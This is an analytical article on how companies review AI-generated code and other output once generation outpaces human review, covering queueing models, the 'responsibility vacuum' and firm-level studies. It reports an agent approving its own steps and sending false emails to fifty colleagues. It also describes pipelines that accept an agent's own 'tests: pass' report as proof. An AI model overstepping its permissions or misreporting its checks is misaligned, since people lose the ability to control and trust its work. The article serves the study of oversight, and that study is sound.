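# Governing AI output in companies when it is produced faster than people can review it

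## How companies review work, and what AI changed

In most organisations, someone other than the writer must approve a piece of work before it takes effect. Software companies call this code review. Accounting firms, law firms and newspapers have their own versions, which usually end in a signature or an initial. Since about 2025, AI systems have produced a growing share of this work, in some companies most of it, and they can produce it faster than staff can read it. The rule that a named person must approve each item has mostly stayed in place.

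AI output here means anything an AI system produces for a company's use, whether code, text, analysis, or a proposed decision or action. Two rates matter for governing it. The generation rate is the number of outputs needing approval that are produced in a given period, and review capacity is the number that the available people can understand and check in the same period. Nearly all good measurements of either rate come from software development, because software teams log every proposed change and approval.

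### What review is for

Review catches errors that writers miss because they tend to see what they meant to write. It also spreads knowledge of the work, so that when something breaks, more than one person knows how to repair it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of code review from what practitioners write about it. In that theory, shared knowledge and ownership of the code come from close reading, which also trains the reviewer for the next review, so reviewers who skim because the queue is long get less practice and can become worse at reading later code. Because the theory is drawn from opinions, it is better evidence of what practitioners believe about review than of how large the effects are.

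Review also determines who is responsible for the work. Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* describes an unusually explicit system, in which a named group of people owns each directory and one of them must approve any change to it. At least one reviewer must also hold a certificate showing that they know what readable code looks like in the programming language used. A tool can do part of the evaluation, but it can't take responsibility for the result. Developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected more automation but repeatedly mentioned the need for human oversight, some of them because of legal exposure.

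### The path of a pull request

Suppose customers complain that a button does nothing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe how developers usually handle such a complaint. A developer takes it from the team's list of issues, makes the fix in a separate branch of the code, and records the work in labelled sets of changes called commits. When the fix seems to work, the developer submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code.

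Automated checks then run on the change, a step known in software as continuous integration. They build the program, run the existing tests and scan for violations of the house style. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) note in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that a pass shows only that the change met these predefined checks. It does not show that the tests were sufficient, that the change suits the design of the system, or that the code does what anybody intended.

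Next a colleague reads the change, perhaps asks for revisions, and approves it, often with "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Someone merges it into the main code, and the team later packages the merged code into a numbered release for users.

Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer studied the code or glanced at a green tick. Studies therefore often infer substantive review, in which a person examines the output itself, from whether the reviewer left a comment. A silent approval has no comment and may or may not follow a real reading. The worrying case is nominal review, in which someone formally approves output without understanding it.

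Other professions follow the same sequence in a simpler form. Audit staff gather evidence, a manager reviews their working papers, and a partner signs the report. A junior lawyer drafts a filing and a supervising lawyer signs it. A reporter files a story and an editor approves it. Even before AI, the person approving the work rarely redid it or read everything behind it. The audit partner relied on more junior people who had done the work and could answer questions about it. A signature has therefore always rested partly on other people's understanding, which is fine as long as there are people who understand the work.

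### Why this once balanced

The load on reviewers used to be modest. *Modern Code Review*, by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, studied the practice at Google in 2018 through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to figures from the paper quoted in Graphite's *Critique and Gerrit*, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Earlier research cited in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found a longer typical review time of about 24 hours at Google, Microsoft and open-source projects.

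Before AI, companies didn't have to plan for review to keep pace with writing, because writing was slow and the people who wrote also reviewed. A change that took two days to write might take an hour to read, and after that much work the writer could explain every odd decision. A company that hired ten more developers also gained ten more reviewers, so the generation rate and review capacity grew roughly together.

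### Three generations of coding tools

AI entered the process in stages, and each stage changed when a person first reads the code. The first stage was autocomplete, which became widely available in June 2022 with GitHub Copilot. (GitHub is the platform that hosts much of the world's software.) As the developer types, the tool suggests the next lines and the developer accepts or rejects them, so a person is still present when each line enters the file.

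Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps and submit the result, arrived in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues call an agent synchronous when it works alongside a person. The developer describes a task, then watches and approves the proposed changes as the agent edits several files, runs tests and tries again. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an example.

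Agents that work alone followed within months. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that a developer can assign to an issue as they would a colleague. It runs in the cloud, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and opens a draft pull request, then notifies the developer when it is done. The boundary between the two kinds of agent has since blurred, because tools such as Claude Code can work either way, depending on how closely someone supervises them.

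The move to agents working alone changes review more than the earlier steps did. Previously, two people read the code in a pull request, the writer and the reviewer, and the writer read it much more deeply. When an agent has worked alone, the reviewer is the first person to read the code, and possibly the only one. The reviewer can ask the agent to explain its work, but someone has to check the explanation too, because it is also AI output.

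Demirer and colleagues measured how much each generation added by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers and comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with supervised agents added, and by 180% with all three generations in use. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases. The first two figures suggest, very roughly, that the average pull request had become about seven times as long. The small rise in releases fits the researchers' explanation that later steps done by people limit the gains. They could judge quality only indirectly, and their data largely miss the software that companies build for internal use.

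### How far generation has moved

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI has risen steeply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share written by its Claude models in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of merged lines across the company, and close to 90% on a minority of teams. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80% of merged code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a comparable percentage for his company in April 2026.

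Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock-market listing, gives the latest figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Over the three months to September 30, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic repeated both figures in an amended prospectus a week later, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covers.

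The figure of 45 is hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of the difference may be real growth over the summer, but the two figures probably measure different things. The 8 describes code merged by a typical engineer, while the 45 is an average over all engineers of code "contributed", which a few people running many agents at once could pull far above the typical level. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, also notes that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", and that it is unclear how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes.

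Anthropic cautions that even the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. For a reviewer, though, quantity is most of the problem. If engineers review one another's work, the code each has to review grows by the same factor as the code each submits. They can use the hours they no longer spend typing for some of this review, but no engineer can spend 45 times as many hours on it, as the higher figure would require. If, for example, an engineer went from spending a fifth of the week on review to spending all of it, review time would grow only fivefold, which is less than even the lower figure requires.

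In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told followers that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by AI (Fortune, 2026). The median Google developer of 2018 would have needed about sixteen weeks to write those 49. Cherny is far from a typical user, and the count doesn't show how big the changes were. But activity across GitHub has also risen sharply, from about one billion commits in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026.

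Companies that use AI heavily now describe the constraint in similar terms. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that the problem extends beyond engineering because its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, gives a more detailed account in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* One pull request there, which included a dashboard rewrite, was too large for any single reviewer to understand. The team tried to split it into smaller requests, but these depended on one another, and one was waiting for a reviewer in a different time zone. By the end of the week the main code was broken.

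Two practitioners writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly argue that product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance and compliance were always what held up releases, rather than typing code. Faster coding therefore leaves more half-finished work waiting at the same stages. This is a reasonable objection to explaining the problem by AI alone, and it seems right as far as it goes. But it also makes the position of reviewers worse, because the extra work reached stages that already had little slack.

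### Who answers, who is liable and who understands

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an output and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Legal liability is narrower. It covers only the consequences that a court or regulator can impose, and the law may place them on the company instead of the person who signed. Understanding is what someone actually knows about the output. The same few people used to have all three, so companies seldom had to say which one an approval showed.

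Romanchuk and Bondar hold that an approver understands a decision only if they can reconstruct, in the time available, what went into it, what happened to it along the way and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to justify answering for it. Even an excellent engineer fails this test when given ninety seconds to review a thousand lines of code. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. This can happen even when everyone follows the procedure exactly.

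The usual reassurance is that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that an automated process can't go ahead until a person acts. Boonstra shows why companies want one. She asked an agent that was set to approve its own steps to add a button to a page. The agent built the button, clicked it, and connected to an outdated email system, and fifty colleagues received false messages. A person asked to confirm the click might well have stopped it. But Boonstra also describes developers who faced a constant stream of small confirmations and began to click "Approve" reflexively, even though they were still in the loop. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A long queue makes this more likely.

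Better AI would ease part of this. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. Fewer errors per line would make each unread line less dangerous, although eight times the code at the same error rate still means eight times the errors. Review also ensures that someone understands the code and can answer for it, which greater accuracy doesn't do. If nobody reads a change, nobody knows how it works and its approver has no basis for answering for it, even if the change is flawless.

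When the signer could not have read the work, a signature might mean that the checks ran or that the signer trusts the system that produced the output. It might only show whom the company should call when something breaks. Any of these could be useful, but a client or colleague who sees the signature will usually assume that the signer read the work.

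## Formal models of overloaded review

Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour day and needs 48 minutes, on average, to check an item properly. That makes ten items a day. If eight arrive each day, the reviewer has time to spare, but an item still spends about half a day in the system between arriving and getting a verdict. Items come in clumps and some take far longer than 48 minutes, so a queue builds up at busy times, and the reviewer can't store the idle minutes from quiet ones. If arrivals and review times both vary at random in the way that textbook queues do, the average works out as

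average days in the system = 1 / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

With eight arrivals a day, this gives a delay of 1 / (10 − 8), or half a day. With 9.5, the delay is two days, four times as long, although the workload has risen by less than a fifth.

With twelve arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. The backlog grows by two items a day, so after 20 working days 40 items are waiting, which is four days of work. The reviewer could keep up by spending 40 minutes on each item instead of 48, and the approvals would look the same as before. Otherwise the company has to let work wait, add reviewers or admit fewer items.

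Several papers from 2026 model this situation to work out which of these happens and what follows from it. Their examples range from software to patent offices. None fits its model to a company's review records, so it remains open whether companies meet the models' assumptions.

### Reading less

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, start from a more general result in queueing theory:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + variability) / 2 × average time per item

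Load is the fraction of the reviewers' time that arriving work takes. Variability measures how much review time differs between items, and is the variance of the time per item divided by the square of its mean. The reviewer with eight arrivals a day has a load of 0.8 and, under the textbook assumptions, a variability of 1. That gives a wait of 0.4 days, plus 0.1 days for the review itself.

AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the wait, because it makes task times more uneven. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a person does a task by hand in about an hour, give or take twenty minutes. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but in 15% of cases an error slips through and takes a little over two hours to repair. The AI route averages only 51 minutes of human time per task, but the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. If a task arrives every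 two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. At that rate, the team is so busy that the saving in average time outweighs the unevenness.

AI can also let an overloaded team keep up, but only if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand and the team gives AI enough of the work. With the same figures, a team that can do one task an hour by hand and receives 1.1 an hour would have to send at least 61% of them to AI. If it receives 1.2 an hour, it can't keep up even by sending all of them.

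The model assumes that the amount of incoming work is fixed, a serious limitation here because AI has increased it. A tool that cuts human time per task by 15% and raises the number of tasks by 20% leaves the team with 2% more work. The result also depends on who fixes the errors. If customers or another department must deal with them, the team's figures will show a saving that the company as a whole did not make.

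Bartolucci and Vivo then let the reviewer choose what to read. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer estimates the chance that it contains an error, and reviews it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

The main drawback of spending reviewer time on a draft is that it delays every draft behind it. The total delay grows with the queue, so the threshold for review rises too. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes drafts with a 30% chance of being wrong without reviewing them, and spends less time on those that still get a review.

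In this model, scrutiny falls just when more drafts need it, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting and makes the best use of scarce time. If the queue is the cause, training people to resist automation bias wouldn't help much. But this result depends on reviewers being able to judge risk at a glance. AI drafts tend to be fluent whether or not they are correct, so a real reviewer may pick the wrong ones to skip.

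### Adding reviewers

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calculates how long hiring more reviewers can delay an overload when the queue is long. Substantive review is possible only while the number of items, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, stays within the reviewer time available. With twelve items a day at 48 minutes each, the reviewer above needs 576 minutes and has 480, enough for 83% of the load.

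Naito assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. The load therefore eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there is at the start. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

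Growth can be much faster in software. The amount of code merged by Anthropic's typical engineer rose eightfold in about two years, which is three doublings. If reviewers had to read all of that code, doubling their capacity would offset about eight months of growth.

The result holds only if review capacity does not compound. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, overload comes only when the load grows faster. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI tools that help people understand code will keep improving or will give a one-time boost. Naito assumes they give a limited boost, which is plausible for tools that leave the reading to a person, but the paper includes no measurements of it.

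Naito also has patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, where anyone can submit and nobody controls the volume. A company decides how many agents it runs, so its overload is partly its own choice, and unlike a patent office, it can reverse that choice. But if demand keeps compounding and the company admits only what its reviewers can handle, the fraction of demand it serves shrinks towards zero and the rest waits.

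### The responsibility vacuum

In the models described so far, review gradually becomes less thorough. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some point it stops informing decisions at all. In their model, while the generation rate G is no higher than review capacity H, the person who approves a change can also understand it. As G rises above H, the time for each decision shrinks. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ (tau), reviewers have too little time to work out what a change does and how it might fail. They keep approving changes, but they rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a green tick.

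They define the resulting responsibility vacuum in logical terms. For a decision D:

vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and no E has both authority over D and the capacity to understand D in time

E can be any person or body. Authority is the formal right to set the decision in motion, whatever its holder understands. A senior engineer who could have explained the change but had no say in it doesn't fill the vacuum, and neither does a manager who approved it unread. The derivation needs five conditions:

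1. The generation rate can outgrow any fixed review capacity.
2. Approval requires a recorded human act, such as a signature or an "LGTM".
3. Nobody owns decisions in batches, so each one needs its own approval.
4. The organisation's incentives favour speed over careful checking.
5. Authority attaches to individual decisions.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as merging code, deploying it or making a payment.

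The examples are short pieces of schematic code. In one, a program that manages coding agents counts a job as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the result has held for two rounds. In another, a later step looks for the text "tests: pass" in the agent's report and accepts it as proof, without running any tests itself. If the change later fails, the reviewer can point to the checks, but the checks rest on the agent's own report, and nobody both authorised the change and understood it. The examples show how such a vacuum could arise, but they aren't evidence of how often one does.

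The threshold τ is the weakest part of the argument. Romanchuk and Bondar never measure it, and they say the argument requires only that some threshold exists. But if G can grow without limit, it will pass any multiple of H, so their requirement is met almost by definition. They also assert, without deriving it, the more interesting claim that understanding collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. Nothing in the queue example shows a collapse when reading time falls from 48 minutes to 40. The reviewer could also read ten of the twelve items properly and approve the other two without doing so, and then the vacuum would cover only those two decisions.

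Some evidence from outside software suggests that review worsens gradually as reviewers get less time, rather than collapsing at a threshold. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Review may still collapse at much shorter reading times. If the decline is gradual, ten per cent more reviewer time always adds some understanding, but past a threshold it adds none until the load is back under that threshold.

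The argument also depends heavily on its conditions. Without the fourth, a company could let the queue grow and its reviewers would still understand what they approved. Without the third and fifth, someone could answer for a whole batch of changes, which Romanchuk and Bondar suggest as a remedy. Although the definition covers everyone, the derivation covers only the reviewer. If the developer who supervised the agent understands the change and also has authority to merge it, there is no vacuum, however little the reviewer read. The argument therefore applies best to agents that work alone and to companies that approve changes one at a time.

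### Whether more automated checks help

After a failure, companies often add automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this makes the vacuum worse in an overloaded team. Reviewers have the same amount of time but more green ticks to read, and because a tick takes far less effort to read than code, their attention moves from the code to the ticks. Over time the team comes to see this as normal, reviewers lose touch with the code, and H itself falls. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the checks correctly test what they cover, but are concerned about how people behave once the checks are in place.

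A formula from the economist Li Gan points the other way. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates producing a first version of something from judging whether it is correct, and calculates how much of the output gets checked:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do, V is the human capacity available, G is the number of items and κ (kappa) is the human effort each item needs. Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of items doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines can do all of the checking, the share stays at 1 however many items there are.

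In this formula, more automation always increases the share checked. If m rises to 0.5 and people still cover half of their part, the share goes from 0.6 to 0.75. But the formula treats human capacity as fixed, while Romanchuk and Bondar claim that it falls when checks multiply. To cancel the gain, human coverage would have to fall very far, from a half to a fifth (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6), and neither paper measures this drop.

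Gan also counts an item as checked if a machine has checked it, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with whether a person understands it. Both papers could be right, in which case adding checks would leave a company with fewer faulty changes and also fewer people who know how its software works.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that working developers who reviewed the output of coding agents mostly skimmed it and relied on test results to judge whether the code was correct. The researchers see these habits as necessary adaptations to the limits developers work under, not as laziness. The finding fits the idea that passed checks replace reading, but it doesn't show that more checks lead to less reading, since the developers might have skimmed just as much with fewer tests.

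### When skipping the check pays

A company may also decide that checking isn't worth the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this choice for the whole economy, giving each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

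The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. It ranges from milliseconds for a compilation error to years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. A company automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker's wage, and checks the result when it can do so within its checking budget. These two decisions sort tasks into four zones, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

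| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20 |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone, here 40%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, here 70 − 50 = 20 points. The gap understates the problem here, because 30 tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can differ from the share of such tasks and use it as a rough gauge. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate and move from the bottom half of the table to the top, but this does not make them cheaper to verify.

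A company might still automate the 30 tasks because it weighs the cost of checking only against the losses it would bear itself. Suppose a check costs $60 and would prevent $200 of expected harm, which makes it worth doing overall. If three-quarters of that harm would fall on customers or other companies, the check saves the company only $50, so the company loses less by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost to others from output that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails to do what people wanted. Legal liability can change the calculation by moving more of the loss back to the company. In an interview with Murray for *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compared the hidden risk to technical debt, the future repair work that programmers create when they take shortcuts.

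More experienced reviewers don't necessarily solve this problem, because they check faster but also cost more. If pay rises faster than experience, verification gets more expensive as reviewers become more experienced, and the company might check less even though it could hire someone able to do it.

The argument about incentives is persuasive and doesn't depend on the more dramatic parts of the paper, such as the possible "Hollow Economy" of high output and little real value. The cost formula is more doubtful. It counts a long feedback delay as a cost of verification because the checker remains answerable until the result is known. By that reasoning, a human manager's five-year plan is also too expensive to verify, yet companies have always acted on such plans. The model should include an estimate of how much riskier an unverified plan is when it comes from a machine instead of a manager,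 but it doesn't. Catalini and colleagues also only sketch the market argument and leave its full treatment to a later version.

### The missing junior loop

Experience appears in the cost formula as something that reviewers already have, but they had to get it somewhere. Catalini and colleagues assume that people learn to judge work by doing it, and that the skill fades without practice. In the simple version of their model,

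change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − (rate of fading × current experience)

Experience then settles at the amount of practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI does half of the routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually halves, and at unchanged wages the cost of verifying every task doubles. Tasks that were affordable to check become too expensive, even if the AI hasn't changed. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of practice the "missing junior loop", because junior staff used to learn on routine work. Senior staff speed up automation, since each correction they make can become training data for the system that replaces them.

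*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reaches a similar result through prices. When checking costs more than the expected benefit, buyers stop trying to distinguish work that rests on years of learning from work that doesn't, and pay the same for both. People who invested in learning then can't compete with output that costs almost nothing to produce. Juniors therefore lose the incentive to learn, rather than the opportunity, as in Catalini's account.

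Gan adds a delay that matters for testing either idea. If a company hires fewer juniors this year, its number of senior reviewers starts to fall only when this year's juniors would have become senior. In Gan's illustration, where 3.3% of senior staff leave each year, half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years, so current data can't confirm or refute such a prediction.

Current data on junior hiring are mixed. Catalini told Murray that "the ladder is breaking", and Murray's article cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Gan compared younger and older workers in US survey data and found no such effect, although the data miss people who never got into an occupation. Gan also cites research in which much of the apparent effect of AI on hiring disappears after accounting for remote work. Even a clear fall in junior jobs would show only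 that there will be fewer senior reviewers. Showing that each reviewer will be worse at judging work would require evidence that people learn judgement through routine practice.

The model's equation assumes that time spent checking AI output adds nothing to a person's experience. Yet many practitioners believe that close reading trains reviewers. If they are right, juniors could learn by reviewing AI output carefully, and the loop would break only when they skimmed it.

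### What would count against the models

In all the models, output can grow much faster than people's capacity to check it, and approvals can continue after careful reading has stopped. None of these results depends on reviewers being careless, and most don't depend on AI being worse than people at the work. The models differ on what happens next, and each makes at least one prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

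| Model | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bartolucci and Vivo | Reviewers skip more items and spend less time on the rest as the queue grows | Reading time and the share of items read stay level in long queues |
| Naito | Hiring and one-off improvements only postpone overload | Review capacity grows by the same yearly percentage as the load, for years |
| Romanchuk and Bondar, on the threshold | Understanding collapses beyond a certain load | Understanding declines steadily as time per item falls |
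| Romanchuk and Bondar, on checks | Overloaded reviewers read less code when a company adds automated checks | Teams that get extra checks read as much as similar teams that don't |
| Gan | Rising volume reduces the share checked most where people must do the checking | The share falls just as much where machines can do it |
| Catalini and colleagues, on incentives | Companies check less when others bear the losses | Companies check equally, whoever bears the losses |
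| Catalini and colleagues, on juniors | People who did little routine work become worse at checking | They check as well as earlier generations did |

Company records can show that reviews have become shorter, but that would fit nearly all of these models, so it wouldn't help much in choosing between them. The experiment on automated checks would be more useful. A large software company could run it in a few months by adding checks for some teams and not others.

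Counting reviews can also give a misleading picture of review capacity. In Gan's study of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them.

Counts of errors are harder still to interpret, because a company sees only the errors that somebody finds. Suppose reviewers get 1,000 changes, of which 5% are faulty, and catch 80% of the faulty ones. They find 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and they catch only 60%, they find 60 and miss 40. The company would record 50% more errors caught, although the number missed had quadrupled.

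## Company and public records of how review changed

Researchers can test some of the models' predictions against software teams' logs of changes, approvals and comments. Three large studies from 2026 use such records. Two of them track review itself, and their findings seem to conflict. In one, which covers hundreds of firms, review became slower and apparently more demanding after coding agents arrived. In the other, at a single company that pushed AI hard, a growing share of changes got little or no human review. All of this evidence comes from software development.

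### How much of the extra code ships

Demirer and colleagues found the widest gap between code written and software released. When developers on GitHub took up agents that work alongside them, they wrote 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more pull requests, but their releases rose by only 20%. Autocomplete had increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

To explain the pattern they use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one can replace the other, and their estimate of 0.25 is low. As an illustration, take a single stage where code and human work have equal weight and both start at 1:

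output = (0.5 / code³ + 0.5 / human work³)^(−1/3)

The powers of three follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code rises by 741%, output rises by 26%, and adding more code cannot raise the gain above that. If human work doubled alongside the 741% rise in code, output would reach two and a half times its starting level.

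The human work in this model need not be review, though. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone spent reading code. They infer a bottleneck from how the gains shrink, and anything else that takes people's time before a release, such as deciding what to build, would shrink them too. Many public projects have a single developer, so there is no reviewer to wait for. Some of the gap may also be delay, since Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later. Part of the shortfall arises after release, so code review can't have caused it. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but people didn't use new apps any more than before in the three months after launch.

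*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses internal company data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity by combining code-change history with task lists, calendars, staff records and the use of AI tools. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026.

Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all firms alike. It isolates the effect of AI only if the adopters would have changed in the same way as the other firms had they not adopted it. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because firms take very different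 lengths of time to vet and pilot a new tool, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing.

In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than the ones on GitHub, probably in part because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly use the tools. Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a task tracker, and found no statistically significant increase. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether tasks had grown, they predicted how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change on average. Reviews took longer and received more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

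So the code was coming in, but little of the expected finished work followed, and review noticeably slowed. This is stronger evidence of a review bottleneck than the GitHub study provides, but it doesn't prove that faster review would have led to more finished work.

### Slower review at hundreds of firms

The economists updated their paper in November 2026, using data up to August from 655 firms instead of 718. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, though the economists treat that estimate as borderline. The effects are larger than in the August version, perhaps because agents had improved or because the set of firms had changed.

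In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. A total can't grow by less than both of its parts, so these are presumably separate estimates on slightly different data. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Firms also seem to have moved people towards review. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

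Earlier the same week, Woodruff had argued in an essay that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without real scrutiny. He changed his mind after seeing these results, and now thinks that the typical firm responds "by reading harder".

The figures may not fully support that conclusion. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. The average pull request also contained about 6% more code, so labour per line stayed roughly the same. This calculation is crude, and the estimates may not cover exactly the same people. Still, it suggests that much of the added time was spent waiting, with authors expecting replies while reviewers were busy elsewhere. Reviews certainly got slower. The extra comments suggest that they also got more demanding, either because reviewers looked more closely or because there was more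 in the code to object to.

New rules could account for some of the slowdown. One of the 21 people the economists interviewed, an engineer, described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. If a firm adopts agents and soon afterwards tightens its rules, its reviews will slow even if the code is as good as before. The comparison between firms can't separate the effect of stricter rules from the effect of the agents' code.

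AI review tools hadn't removed the bottleneck either. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed one large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and likewise found that using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

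According to the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company therefore can't easily move reviewers from a quiet part of its system to an overloaded one, and a new hire adds little capacity until they have learned the code. Because the load keeps growing while new reviewers learn, hiring would help for even less time than Naito calculated.

The economists also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the slow case. These numbers show how much a company might think it stands to gain from faster approvals, but they are not forecasts, because the model was built to explain a bottleneck. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger gain by widening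 automatic approval or setting targets for time to merge. Either change would look the same on a dashboard as a real improvement in review.

### Thinner review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limits on how much AI they could use. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

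Output doubled in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. They also looked for signs that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to hit the target, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

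The company had more active developers by then, and its total volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times the early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose much faster, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

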